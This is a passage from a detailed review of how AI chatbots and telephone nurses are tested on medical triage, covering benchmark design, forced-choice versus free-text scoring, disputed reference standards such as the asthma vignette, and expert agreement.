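The participants were also working from scripts that contained the relevant facts, some of which a real patient might not have noticed or thought important. This would have made their messages better than real ones. But they were not ill and had little reason to keep typing until the chatbot understood them, which could have made their messages worse. Only studies with actual patients can show which effect was stronger. All three models also date from 2024, and a newer one might get more information from the same participants by asking better questions.

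Ranji concludes that human clinicians are currently better at real-world triage because they are trained to work with unstructured and incomplete information. That is plausible, but neither Bean's study nor the ChatGPT Health test had clinicians interview the same patients. The Dutch triagers could have asked questions but mostly did not, so human triage may be worse than Ranji assumes.

### Do chatbots ask for what is missing?

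Most tests don't let the model ask questions. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, for example, used 50 simulated vignettes with a single fixed prompt and one reply each. According to its limitations section, this design did not test the models' ability to obtain more history or to spot distortions in a patient's account.

In CARE-Bench, the test by Hua and colleagues that releases a patient's story in stages, asking for more information can be the right answer. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to rebuild 500 cases from medical conversations and consultations, and people reviewed the cases it flagged. Each stage has one right next step: ask for more information, advise self-care or monitoring, recommend a non-urgent appointment, or recommend urgent care. Eleven models replied in their own words to 269 stages, once with only the patient's text and once with an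 added instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. GPT-5.5 then sorted each reply into one of the four steps.

At 74 of the stages, the right step was to ask the patient for more information. The models did this in 19.0% of their replies without the instruction and 33.5% with it. Their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment straight away, in 282 of 814 replies without the instruction and 338 of 814 with it. They were much better at recognising danger once the patient had described it, and recommended urgent care in about three-quarters of the stages that called for it.

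GPT-5.5 classified each reply by the step it mainly communicated, so the 19.0% leaves out replies that asked a question but mainly gave advice. A reply can do both, as ChatGPT's answer to the dizzy user did. Two human reviewers agreed with 95% and 85% of the classifications in a sample of 120 replies. The stricter reviewer disagreed most about replies that were cut short or began with questions. The researchers had limited replies to 300 tokens, or roughly 225 words, which may have affected 14% of those without the instruction. A length limit first removes any questions at the end of a reply. The models probably ask somewhat more often than the figures suggest, though a question at the bottom of a long list of advice may go unanswered.

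Like the Dutch triagers, the chatbots tend to give advice before they know enough, but the results differ. The triagers usually advised self-care, which led to under-triage in 41% of calls and over-triage in 1%. The models in CARE-Bench more often recommended an appointment, and when ChatGPT Health had no measurements, it sent nearly all the patients who could have stayed at home to a doctor. The telephone evidence is therefore a good reason to test whether chatbots ask questions, but a poor guide to how many emergencies they will miss if they do not. A chatbot that did not know about the boy's fall might still suggest seeing a doctor, although perhaps not the same evening.

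Hua and colleagues also looked separately at the last stage of each case, when the model had everything the patient would disclose. In the 62 cases they analysed, average accuracy was 46.5% over all stages and 59.2% at the last one. With the added instruction, it was 58.4% and 73.9%. The extra facts may have helped, but accuracy could rise even if they did not, because asking is the step that models most often get wrong and it is less often the right step at the last stage. The models got every stage right in 22.0% of cases without the instruction and 34.9% with it, so a test that scores only the complete case can miss many earlier mistakes.

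Even these cases are probably tidier than real conversations. The patients in CARE-Bench always give the next piece of information, while a real user may answer indirectly, misunderstand the question or leave.

### Vignettes with too little in them

The lower-bound argument assumes that vignettes are complete, but some apparently are not. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, describe a triage system that uses a language model to answer the questions in a commercial telephone guideline from the note a nurse makes during a call. The most urgent question answered "yes" determines the level of care. The system was right for 95% of 566 scenarios written by the guideline's publisher. That figure is flattering, as Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge, because each scenario was designed to test one question in the same guideline and contained the details needed to answer it.

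They then tried the system on two older sets of vignettes. It chose the right level for 41% of the 43 vignettes from a study of GPT-3 and 58% of the 37 from a 2015 audit of symptom checkers. Clinical experts judged that the vignettes in both sets lacked detail and that a triager following the guideline would have needed to ask a clarifying question.

The system treats anything the note does not mention as absent, which is part of the problem. This is reasonable if a nurse has already asked about the important symptoms and written down the answers, but risky with a short vignette, whose writer may never have considered whether the patient had a stiff neck. In more than half of its errors on the GPT-3 set, the system found no positive answer and so gave no advice. In the older set, most errors were wrong levels of care. The Dutch triagers made much the same assumption when they advised self-care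 without asking whether the boy had fallen.

The experts' judgement deserves some caution because it excuses a poor result for the system under test, and the paper does not break it down by vignette. A detailed guideline may also require facts that an experienced doctor could do without. But if the experts are right, researchers have been testing software on some vignettes that a careful nurse would not have triaged without asking for more information. A chatbot that has to answer anyway can make mistakes that one question would have prevented, so its error rate on those vignettes could be higher than in real conversations where it asks. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version of their system that marks unmentioned findings as unknown and either asks the caller about them or passes the case to a nurse.

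## How the form of the answer changes the score

Chatbots reply to users in sentences, but a triage test needs a level of urgency that can be marked right or wrong. In a forced-choice test, the model picks the level from a fixed list. In a free-text test, the model answers in its own words and a judge then assigns the level. Switching between the two formats can change the measured rate of under-triage in emergencies by almost 30 percentage points, even when the patient's message stays the same.

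### One letter and no questions

The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the prompts in full. The team told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to reply with an explanation of up to 150 words, one letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and a confidence figure from 0 to 100%. It had to pick a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

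One of the journal's reviewers doubted that real patients write like this, and suggested letting the model answer freely and sorting the answers into triage levels afterwards. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that fixed letters make the results reproducible and leave scorers less to interpret. They had not tried any other prompts. They kept the format but added as a limitation that open questions might produce more hedged advice. OpenAI also objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse, a British magazine for general practitioners.

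The confidence figure was little help in spotting wrong answers. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for incorrect ones, and the team found no clear link between confidence and accuracy among answers to the same vignette.

The explanations sometimes gave more urgent advice than the chosen letter. In one wrong answer about the patient with ketoacidosis, ChatGPT Health chose C, a doctor within 24–48 hours, but added that the patient should seek emergency care sooner if vomiting persisted. It also chose C in an answer that described the asthma patient's condition as unstable and in need of prompt treatment. Part of the difficulty is that no letter fits advice to see a doctor within a few hours, since C allows a wait of up to two days and D means now.

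### Two experiments with opposite results

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format matters in two experiments, reported in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The first used 17 scenarios that AI models had written under a physician's direction. Five models answered patient-style messages with and without restrictions like those in the ChatGPT Health test. They chose the right triage level in 63.6% of the restricted answers and 70.1% of the unrestricted, free-text ones.

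The difference was much larger for one asthma case, which each model answered 25 times in each format. When the models had to pick a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended emergency care, GPT-5.2 did in 16% of answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 24%. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats. Having to pick a letter seems to have caused the problem, rather than the other restrictions. On a small set of asthma and ketoacidosis prompts, GPT-5.2 was right in 5 of 10 answers whether or not the team banned outside information, banned questions or limited the length, and in all 10 when it could answer in prose.

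However, the ChatGPT Health test used a different asthma case. When the team gave GPT-5.2 that test's original vignette without measurements, in the original forced-choice format, it chose the emergency department for all 16 variants. Claude Opus did so for only seven, reversing the two models' order. When GPT-5.2 answered more natural versions of that vignette in free text, judges placed all four answers below the emergency level. The asthma case also explains little of the higher average in free text. Most of that gain came from the two Claude models, and asthma can account for at most 5 of the roughly 43 extra right answers they gave.

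The second experiment tested six models on the plainest variants of the 60 vignettes from the ChatGPT Health test. The team rewrote each vignette as a message a patient might send, keeping the facts the same, and a clinician checked the rewrites. The models answered both wordings in both formats. Two AI judges then assigned a triage level to each free-text answer. They were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditional advice attached to it.

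| Right level chosen | Forced choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient-style rewrite | 84.4% | 78.7% |

With the original wording, the format made little difference. With the rewrites, accuracy was 5.7 points lower in free text, whereas in the first experiment it was 6.4 points higher. The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The significance tests treat the results as independent, although the 60 vignettes describe only 30 patients and the same six models answered all of them.

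Fraile Navarro and colleagues do not think the two experiments conflict. The first used different cases with less detail, and its free-text condition removed the answer format and other instructions at the same time, while the second changed one element at a time. They consider the judging the most important factor, because a judge has to reduce a long answer to one of four levels but can read a letter answer directly. This may well explain why free text did worse in the second experiment, but it cannot explain the reversal by itself, because judges also scored the free text in the first. The different cases and instructions are therefore the more likely reasons for the reversal.

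In an earlier version of the paper, which reported only the first experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued that natural interaction restores triage performance. They now state that this does not hold in general. They also changed the title, in which they had blamed the evaluation format and "not model capability".

### What the free-text "misses" advised

The answer format mattered most for the four vignettes that produced the headline rate of 51.6%. The table shows how many answers sent the patient to the emergency department, with two numbers where the judges disagreed.

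| Vignette | Original wording, forced choice | Original wording, free text | Rewrite, free text | Rewrite, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
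| Under-triage, all four | 16.7% | 35.4% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

The 50.0% for free text is close to ChatGPT Health's 51.6%, but it isn't a replication because the errors were different. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the ketoacidosis patient only when it had his measurements, whereas the six models did so in free text only when they lacked them.

The free-text answers that under-triaged were also only one level too low. Whenever a judge scored one of these answers below D, the score was C. For the ketoacidosis patient without measurements, the models typically wrote that this looked like ketoacidosis. They told him to check his glucose and ketones now, to see a doctor today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he could not take them. For the asthma patient without measurements, they advised care within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department. The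 judges scored this same-day advice as C.

Someone who followed the advice might still have reached hospital in time. The ketoacidosis vignette without measurements describes the same man as the version with them, whose glucose was 320 mg/dL. One of the models' conditional answers set the threshold for going to the emergency department at 250 mg/dL, so he would go if he owned a meter, used it and acted on the result. Scoring the answer C counts the advice as a failure for every such patient, while scoring it D counts it as a success for all of them. Nobody has measured what share of patients would carry out the check correctly, but if 70% did and the rest waited, the advice would have a sensitivity of 70%.

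Conditional advice was common throughout the free-text answers. In a keyword search of 720 answers to the rewrites, 60% made more urgent care depend on something the model did not know, 37% asked the patient at least one question, and 9% asked for a measurement before deciding. Of the 48 answers about the four emergency vignettes, 34 were conditional. The keyword search is crude, and it also counts answers that recommend a definite level of care and then add a warning.

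Leaving out measurements had a larger effect on under-triage in this experiment than in the ChatGPT Health test, where under-triage was almost the same with and without them. Across all the rewrites, the judges recorded under-triage 103 times in answers to messages without measurements and 34 times in answers to messages with them. The difference between the two tests suggests that ChatGPT Health's forced-choice result is an unreliable guide to how other chatbots handle missing measurements when they answer in prose.

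### A change in the advice or a change in the scoring?

Models under-triaged the rewrites in 50.0% of free-text answers and 20.8% of forced-choice answers, but the two figures come from separate answers. A model that chose D might have given the same advice in free text and received a C from the judge. Or the list of letters might have made it choose more urgent care than it would otherwise have recommended. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these explanations, although elsewhere in the paper they write that the content of the advice does not change. The instructions also differed, because the forced-choice version of the rewrites banned any explanation. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing each model its own free-text answer and asking it to choose the matching letter.

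One result in the table does isolate the effect of scoring. Two judges scored the same six free-text answers to the original wording of the ketoacidosis vignette without measurements. One judge counted one answer as sending the patient to the emergency department, and the other counted five. The under-triage rate was therefore 83% or 17%, depending on the judge. The judges disagreed on only 11.5% of answers overall, but this disagreement occurred in the kind of case that determines the headline rate.

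The experiments do not show that the format caused ChatGPT Health's errors. The team tested general models through a programming interface rather than ChatGPT Health itself, which ran on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, according to the original study's log. In the original format, all six models sent the asthma patient with measurements to the emergency department in both attempts, while ChatGPT Health under-triaged him in 13 of 16. Since the format was the same, something else must have contributed, perhaps the model or the way OpenAI had set it up.

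The variants might also matter, because the six models were tested on only the plainest one. In that variant, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a fairer comparison for their results than the 51.6%. But this comparison uses only four answers, and it happens to favour ChatGPT Health, which got the asthma vignette with measurements right in the plainest variant and wrong in 13 of the other 15.

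### Turning conditional advice into a letter

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a single-letter answer leaves out. One vignette describes symptoms of very high blood pressure but gives no reading. The physicians in the original test accepted either C or D. Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, asked for the reading and gave different advice for each range.

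| Patient's reading | Advice | Matching letter |
|---|---|---|
| Over 180/120 | Emergency department now | D |
| 140–180 | Clinic the same or next day | C |
| Lower | Doctor within one to two weeks | B |

Both AI judges scored the answer as B, below either accepted level. With a different rule, the same text would have been correct. A judge who scored the most urgent branch would have chosen D. A judge who scored the branch that applied to this patient would have needed his reading, which is exactly what the model had asked for. (The paper is inconsistent about how this answer counted in the results. The main text describes it as converted to an acceptable letter, but the appendix gives the B.)

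Always scoring the most urgent branch would be too generous, because a chatbot could get every emergency right by ending each reply with advice to go to hospital if things get worse. The judges in the free-text experiment had good reason to ignore such warnings, but this meant they also ignored a glucose check that the patient could do at once.

In CARE-Bench, Hua and colleagues score a conditional reply according to whether the condition is about the present or the future. If the chatbot needs more facts before it can recommend any care, its reply counts as asking for more information. Advice to stay at home can include a warning about what to do if symptoms change later without being counted as urgent care. The AI model that sorts the replies is not given the right answer, so it cannot interpret a vague reply to match it.

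CARE-Bench also counts same-day care as urgent. If a chatbot told the asthma patient to see a doctor within hours, CARE-Bench would score the advice as urgent care, while the judges using the four letters would score it as a missed emergency. Two tests could therefore produce very different under-triage rates for the same advice, even if both rated the patient as equally ill.

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues tried a fifth label, "deferred", for answers that do not commit to a level until the patient supplies more information. Both judges applied it to only four of Gemma 3 12B's 60 answers, two from another small model, Qwen3-8B, and none from the smaller Gemma 3 4B. These shares are far below the 60% of the larger models' answers that were conditional, partly because the label excludes answers that give a main recommendation along with an "if". In these small models, deferred answers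 explained little of the difference between formats. Most of the answers that differed were one level apart.

### Where the difference appears inside a model

The same paper looks for the source of the difference inside the three small models. Anyone can download these open-weight models, so researchers can inspect the numbers they compute as they process a vignette. The team trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to tell from those numbers whether the right answer could be the emergency department. If a probe succeeds, the numbers contain information about urgency, though the model may not use it.

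When the probes used the numbers for the vignette itself, they ranked an emergency as more urgent than a non-emergency at least 95% of the time in both formats, compared with 50% for guessing. When they used the numbers from just before the model chose a letter, the figure fell to 87% for the smaller Gemma model, 84% for the larger one and 53% for Qwen.

The team also used a tool that splits the numbers into features that each respond to a particular kind of text. The medical features they identified were active while the model read the vignette but not when it chose the letter. In the two Gemma models, over 91% of the measured influence on the letter came from features that responded most strongly to the answer instructions. This suggests that the format affects how the model chooses its answer, not how it reads the case.

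Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The models process text from left to right, and the vignette came before the answer instructions, so the instructions could not have affected how the models processed it. This largely guaranteed that the formats would look similar at that stage, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues recognise. They also tested each probe on one vignette at a time, although every patient appears in two. The probe had therefore been trained on the other version of the same patient, with the same right answer, which may have inflated its score. Information about urgency also faded by about as much just before a free-text answer, so the fading does not explain why the formats differ. When the team weakened features linked to the format or pushed the model's internal numbers away from it, at most two of 60 answer letters changed. The cause of the difference between formats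 remains unknown, although the probes show where it appears.

With the patient-style messages, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy was 16.7 percentage points higher in free text than in forced choice, but Gemma 3 12B's was 10 points lower. Qwen's was 6.7 points lower in free text, which could be chance. The researchers then tried all 23 other ways of matching the answer letters to the levels of care. This raised Gemma 3 4B's forced-choice accuracy from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to its 71.7% in free text. Much of this model's apparent weakness at triage came from how the test labelled the options.

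### Rates and rankings

The answer format also affects scores in tests of other medical tasks, though not always in the same direction. In *ROUNDS* (2026), seven models named the right diagnosis in 76.9% of cases on average when they could choose from a list, and in 57.0% without one. A list that includes the right diagnosis is a strong hint. Triage levels reveal less because the four options are the same for every patient, so a triage test may not show as large a gap.

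Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems six difficult cases, mostly orthopaedic, in both free-text and multiple-choice formats. In 16 of the 42 comparisons, the system passed in only one format, which was free text in ten and multiple choice in six. Six of the ten involved the same neck problem, so the small advantage for free text may not apply to other cases.

A test can give misleading rates and still rank models correctly. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) tested 23 models on questions about hospital discharge summaries and found a correlation of about 0.95 between their multiple-choice and free-text accuracy. A developer choosing between those models could use the cheaper multiple-choice format with little risk of misranking them.

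The same may not be true of triage. In the experiment with patient-style rewrites, four of the six models gained between 4 and 13 points when they had to choose a letter, while the two Gemini models changed by less than two. Models with similar scores in one format could therefore easily rank in the opposite order in the other. Other instructions matter too. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider separately how serious a problem is and how soon the patient must be seen, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0%, the highest score in the paper, though in a single run.

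### Nurses have to choose a category too

Forced choice is much less artificial for a triage nurse. Janiszewski and colleagues describe a job in which the nurse has to choose between an ambulance, an emergency department, an appointment and care at home. The nurse may explain the decision at length, but the urgency code determines who comes and how soon. The actors in the Dutch study by Giesen and colleagues asked nurses how urgent a case was, which is a judgement nurses make on every call.

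A chatbot that answers D does not send an ambulance, and two users may reasonably act on the same mixed reply in different ways. A forced-choice score is therefore more informative for software that assigns patients to a service than for a public chatbot. To evaluate a chatbot, researchers would need to find out what people do after reading its reply.

Nurses also give conditional advice, but usually after choosing a level. They tell callers to ring back if a fever lasts or a child becomes drowsy, which nobody can know during the call. The ketoacidosis patient's glucose is different, because a nurse could ask for it before deciding. The forced-choice test makes the chatbot commit to a level, as a nurse must, but doesn't let it ask questions first, as a nurse could. The Norwegian nurses who sorted written scenarios couldn't ask questions either, so their scores have the same weakness.

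A nurse's code is also an imperfect record of the advice. In some of the Dutch stroke calls, the code no longer matched the nurse's decision, so doctors had to work out the final level. Their task was much like that of the judges of free text, but they could hear the nurse's questions and the caller's answers.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test closer to a telephone triage call. Researchers would prepare the patient's answers in advance, let the model ask questions, and score its advice only after it had received the replies. They consider this the most important experiment missing from the research, including their own.

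## Who decides what the right urgency was

A test that lets the model ask questions still needs a right urgency level to compare its advice with. Researchers can base that level on the judgement of experts, the judgement of the doctor who later saw the patient, or the final diagnosis. Each reflects different information about the patient, so the choice between them may change whether a decision counts as right.

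### Chest discomfort, judged by the diagnosis

Dutch researchers studied 2,023 people who phoned one of nine out-of-hours centres between 2014 and 2016 with pain, pressure or tightness in the chest. They listened to recordings of the calls and obtained the final diagnoses from the patients' own doctors. An acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or a sudden shortage of blood to the heart that may lead to one, was diagnosed in 227 patients. Another 58 had a different life-threatening condition, such as a blood clot in the lung. The researchers counted these 285 patients as needing a high-urgency response, which meant an ambulance or a doctor within an hour.

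| | Level from the triage software | Final level, after nurses' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Callers given high urgency | 59.7% | 68.5% |
| Sensitivity | 73% | 86% |
| Specificity | 43% | 34% |

By this standard, the nurses' final decisions under-triaged 41 of the 285 patients and over-triaged about 1,140 of the other 1,738. Neither number is a count of mistakes, because doctors diagnose an acute coronary syndrome largely from blood tests and heart tracings, which a nurse on the phone does not have.

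*Missed acute coronary syndrome during telephone triage* compares 15 calls in which triage missed the syndrome with 120 other calls about chest discomfort. Patients in the missed cases were more likely to have pain somewhere other than behind the breastbone (63.3% against 24.7%) and less likely to be taking cardiovascular drugs. Many of them therefore sounded less like typical heart patients. But nurses consulted the supervising doctor in 86.7% of the missed cases and only 49.2% of the others, so many of the missed cases probably seemed doubtful at the time.

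The diagnosis is an even poorer guide to over-triage. About 14% of callers were dangerously ill. The share was 18% among those the nurses gave high urgency and still 6% among those they gave low urgency. Because the risk differed so little between the two groups, a nurse may be right to send someone for an examination within the hour even if the cause turns out to be a strained muscle. The right urgency depends on the risk at the time of the call, and most people with a 14% risk of a life-threatening condition turn out not to have one.

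But some of the over-triage was probably avoidable. *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score* reports that two scoring rules for chest pain were more efficient than the Dutch software, without missing more of the seriously ill patients. The rules still missed some of these patients, which may be hard to avoid with any rule that relies on what callers say.

Researchers also have to choose which outcomes count and how quickly patients with those outcomes should have received help. Of the 41 under-triaged patients, 36 were given an urgency level that meant help within three hours. Accepting that delay as correct would have raised sensitivity from 86% to 98%, but three hours is a long wait for someone having a heart attack. Three patients with an acute coronary syndrome never went to hospital because they had a short life expectancy from cancer. If a nurse gave one of them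 low urgency, it would count as an error under this standard even if care at home was the right decision.

*Evaluation of telephone triage among chest pain patients in out-of-hours primary care*, another Dutch study, uses a broader category of "major events". With this outcome, the same software had almost the same specificity as in the other study, but its sensitivity was ten points higher, at 83.0%. Sensitivity rose to 89.4% and specificity to 61.9% when the researchers also considered what happened after the call, including further assessment by general practitioners. These last two figures describe the whole service, because a doctor may have corrected the nurse's decision. The two studies also had different patients, so the choice of outcome may explain only part of the difference.

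Outcomes can be hard to obtain. The researchers had no diagnosis for another 972 people who had called about chest discomfort. These callers resembled the 2,023 whose diagnosis was known, so the missing diagnoses may have biased the results less than missing outcomes did in the SALOMON study, where the nurse's decision affected whose outcome the researchers knew.

### Experts and treating doctors

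An expert who listens to the recording can judge the nurse on what the caller said. But if the expert knows that the patient had a heart attack, the warning signs may seem obvious and the nurse's questions inadequate. This hindsight bias is a particular problem in reviews of serious incidents, which begin with the bad outcome.

In *Limited reliability of experts' assessment of telephone triage in primary care patients*, Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (2020) had 15 experts who did not know the outcomes listen to the 15 missed cases and 120 other calls, matched by sex and approximate age. The experts rated triage as unsafe in 73.3% of the missed cases and 22.5% of the others.

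The recordings did contain some clues, because the experts recognised 86% of the acute coronary syndromes (the sensitivity), all of which the nurses had missed. But the experts also suspected the syndrome in about half of the people who did not have it (specificity 51%). Equally suspicious nurses would send many healthy people to hospital. The study had no group of experts who knew the outcomes, so it does not show how much hindsight would have changed the ratings.

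The experts also disagreed with each other. The intraclass correlation for their safety ratings was 0.16, where 1 means perfect agreement. Roughly speaking, only 16% of the variation in these ratings came from differences between the calls, and the rest came from differences between the experts and from chance.

Expert ratings and diagnoses can give very different error rates for the same kind of call. The experts rated 22.5% of the comparison calls as unsafe, whereas 2% of the 2,023 callers in the larger study were dangerously ill and received too low an urgency. Both can be true because a nurse can handle a call unsafely without the patient coming to harm. An audit's rate of unsafe calls is therefore not comparable with an under-triage rate based on diagnoses.

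Unreliable ratings can also push an error rate up, for the same reason that a search of chatbot logs for rare emergencies produces false alarms. If nurses under-triage 30 of 1,000 callers, and an assessor misjudges 5% of those calls and 5% of the rest, the measured rate will be nearly 8% instead of 3%. This could have affected the Danish audit in *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, though leaving out the mild errors should have reduced the problem.

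The doctor who later sees the patient can examine them, which neither the nurse nor the expert can do. In the Belgian waiting-room study of 1,733 patients, the doctor's opinion was a sensible guide to where the patient should have gone, but a harsh standard for judging an operator who had only the patient's description. Each doctor usually judges only their own patients, so the study cannot show whether another doctor would have agreed.

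### Three physicians and a kappa of 0.90

A panel that sets the right urgency for each case in advance can't be swayed by hindsight and doesn't depend on outcome data that may be missing. It also works from the same written case as the triager. But when researchers drop unclear cases, as the 1733 working group did, they remove some of the uncertainty that makes real triage difficult.

For the ChatGPT Health test, one member of the team collected the relevant guidelines for every scenario. He was also one of the three physicians who set the levels, all of them authors of the study. The *Peer Review File* of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives their agreement as a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90, which corrects for chance as follows:

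κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed share of agreement between pairs of raters, and Pₑ is the share expected if they chose levels at random but used each level as often as they actually did. If raters used four levels equally often, they would agree by chance 25% of the time. Two raters with a kappa of 0.90 would then agree on about 93% of cases, and two with a kappa of 0.50 on about 63%.

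In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, a larger group of 50 clinicians rated 112 vignettes, with five to eight ratings for each, and reached a kappa of 0.502. At least three-quarters of the raters agreed on one level for only 62 of the vignettes. For another 48, the researchers accepted either of two neighbouring levels, and they left the last two out of this analysis. Psychiatric urgency may be harder to judge than physical illness, which could explain part of the difference from the kappa of 0.90 in the ChatGPT Health test. But the three physicians in that test were also colleagues using the same collection of guidelines. Their kappa shows that they interpreted the guidelines in much the same way, and is weak evidence of how often an outside doctor would choose the same level.

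Majority votes can hide disagreement too. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked three physicians yes-or-no questions about each case, such as whether the patient could manage at home, and took the majority answer as correct. By this standard, physicians were right 90.5% of the time and GPT-4o 91.7%. But every split vote counts one physician as wrong, so GPT-4o's higher score does not show that it has better judgement. If the physicians' score comes from the same votes, they must have split on about 28% of the questions. Replacing one physician could have reversed many of those answers. The physicians agreed least on whether patients could manage at home, the judgement that determines whether a chatbot has over-triaged.

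### Did the asthma patient need an emergency department?

For the asthma patient, the panel accepted only D, the emergency department now, but ChatGPT Health usually chose C, a doctor within 24–48 hours. The headline rate of emergency under-triage depends heavily on whether the panel was right to accept only D.

The case for D is strongest in the vignette with measurements. The patient's oxygen level is slightly low, at 93–94%, and their peak flow (how fast they can blow air out) is 320 litres a minute, compared with a personal best of 520. Their blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast enough to lower it, so a raised level can mean that they are tiring. According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, these results together indicate impending respiratory failure. Ramaswamy and colleagues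 told the reviewers that ChatGPT Health had identified the raised carbon dioxide and then explained it away, which they likened to waiting for the emergency to become undeniable. In Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026), an outside researcher also warned that telling someone to wait 48 hours during an asthma attack is dangerous.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues, whose replication used the same vignettes, question whether D is the only defensible answer for someone who can still speak in full sentences after using an inhaler four times. They also point out that the vignette has the same label with and without measurements. The version without them lacks the carbon dioxide result, the best argument for D. The model is therefore judged partly on facts it does not have, much like the nurses whom the Dutch researchers judged by later blood tests.

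One of the guidelines that the panel cited, the asthma action plan from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, does not settle how urgent this case was. The patient's peak flow is 62% of their best, which is in the plan's middle, yellow zone, above the red zone's cutoff of 50% (NHLBI, 2007). A patient can also be in the red zone because quick-relief medicine has not helped, and this patient's inhaler had given only partial relief. Even for the red zone, EPA's *Asthma Action Plan* (2023) instructs patients to take more medicine and call the doctor at once, and to go to hospital or call an ambulance if they are still in the red zone after 15 minutes and have not reached the doctor. This is far more urgent than C but slightly less urgent than D. The plan is also meant for patients at home, who would not know their carbon dioxide level.

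On this evidence, D is well supported for the vignette with measurements and debatable for the one without. ChatGPT Health usually chose C even when it had the measurements, and those answers would still be errors if D were wrong for the vignette without them.

### What the blinded clinician thought

In the replication, a physician with experience of emergency departments and remote triage checked a sample of 24 free-text answers without knowing which levels the two AI judges had assigned. Of the 23 answers that could be compared, the physician agreed with at least one judge on 14 and with both on four.

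To find out why, Fraile Navarro and colleagues went back to 15 contested answers and asked the physician what the model had literally recommended and what urgency would have been appropriate. The physician agreed with at least one judge about what the model had recommended in all 15 cases, but chose an urgency within the benchmark's accepted range in only 6. The team concluded that most of the remaining disagreement was about the benchmark's standard, not about how to read the answers.

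The figure of 6 out of 15 overstates the disagreement, because an answer could be included in this group because the physician's first label was outside the accepted range. The other eight answers had no such conflict. If the physician also considered the benchmark's range appropriate for those eight, the total would be 14 of 23, or 61%. Even that figure comes from a sample in which the team deliberately included many difficult answers.

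The physician rated 20 of 23 answers as safe. A safe answer can still be an error, for example if it sends someone to hospital unnecessarily. The sample was too small and too unusual to estimate how often answers would be unsafe in ordinary use, though three in 23 would be a worrying rate. Fraile Navarro and colleagues warn against treating the audit as evidence that any model's advice is safe.

A second clinician might also have disagreed with the first, as the experts on chest discomfort did with each other. The first, a physician, was an author of the study, as were the three members of the original panel. The same physician checked 16 answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues' work on small models, with "deferred" as a fifth option, and chose it for six. A panel that must assign a level to every vignette cannot record that a case needs more information.

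### One set of answers, three under-triage rates

Changing which levels count as correct changes the published rate for emergencies for the same 64 responses. The replication's physician considered C appropriate for one answer about the asthma patient and one about the ketoacidosis patient, both without measurements. One reasonable alternative is therefore to accept C or D for both patients when measurements are missing. Another is to treat the asthma patient as borderline in both versions, as the panel did with 12 other scenarios, including suspected appendicitis.

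| Standard | Under-triaged responses | Share of responses for which only D is correct | Share of all 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only D is correct for both patients (published) | 33 | 33 of 64 (52%) | 52% |
| C is also correct when there are no measurements | 18 | 18 of 32 (56%) | 28% |
| C is also correct for the asthma patient | 5 | 5 of 32 (16%) | 8% |

The second standard is more lenient than the published one, but it gives a higher rate if the calculation includes only cases that require D, because it removes 17 correct responses as well as 15 errors. If the calculation includes all 64 responses, the rate falls by almost half.

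A stricter panel could have moved the rate in the other direction. If it had required the emergency department for suspected appendicitis or bleeding in the upper gut, every C that ChatGPT Health gave those patients would have counted as a missed emergency.

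## Behaviour in a known test and behaviour in ordinary work

Even with an agreed standard for the right urgency, a test score predicts real triage only if the triager behaves the same way under test as in ordinary work. Examinations measure competence, which is what a doctor can do. Medical educators distinguish this from performance, which is what the doctor does in daily practice and what patients depend on.

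### The same doctors at work and in an examination

In *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?*, Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues (1991) measured how 34 Dutch general practitioners behaved in a known test and in ordinary work. The doctors had agreed to let actors visit them as patients in the next three years, without knowing when or how often. At least a year later, four actors visited each doctor during ordinary surgery hours for a tension headache, acute diarrhoea, a painful shoulder or a routine diabetes check. No doctor detected an actor in any of the study's 156 visits.

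Five months after the visits, the doctors came to the medical school and saw the same four cases, played by different actors. This time they knew it was a test, and the researchers asked them to do their best, with no time pressure. After both rounds, the actors reported what each doctor had done. National guidelines determined whether an action was obligatory, intermediate (not essential but harmless) or superfluous.

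| Average total for the four consultations | At work | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory actions (out of 68) | 37.1 | 49.1 |
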